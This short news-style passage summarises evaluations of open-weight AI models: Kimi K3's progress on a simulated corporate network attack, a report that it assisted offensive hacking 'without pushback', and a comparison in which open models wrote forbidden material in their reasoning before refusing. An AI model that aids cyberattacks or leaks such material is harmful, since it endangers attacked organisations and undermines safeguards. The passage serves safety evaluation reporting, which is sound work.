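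TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* reports that government agencies evaluated Kimi K3's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directed it and gave it initial access. Although the test differs from OpenAI's simulated networks of 2025, where every model scored zero without hints, the increase in ability is clear.

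According to Forkast, Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking "without pushback" during evaluation. If that is typical, its safety gap for cyberattacks is close to zero, because it had almost no safeguard to remove.

The cloud company Ubicloud writes that dedicated safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist", and describes its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra with the closed model Opus 4.8 as the first public one it knows of. Opus 4.8 did better, partly because the open models often included the forbidden material in their written reasoning before properly refusing in their final answers. Anyone running the weights can read that reasoning.
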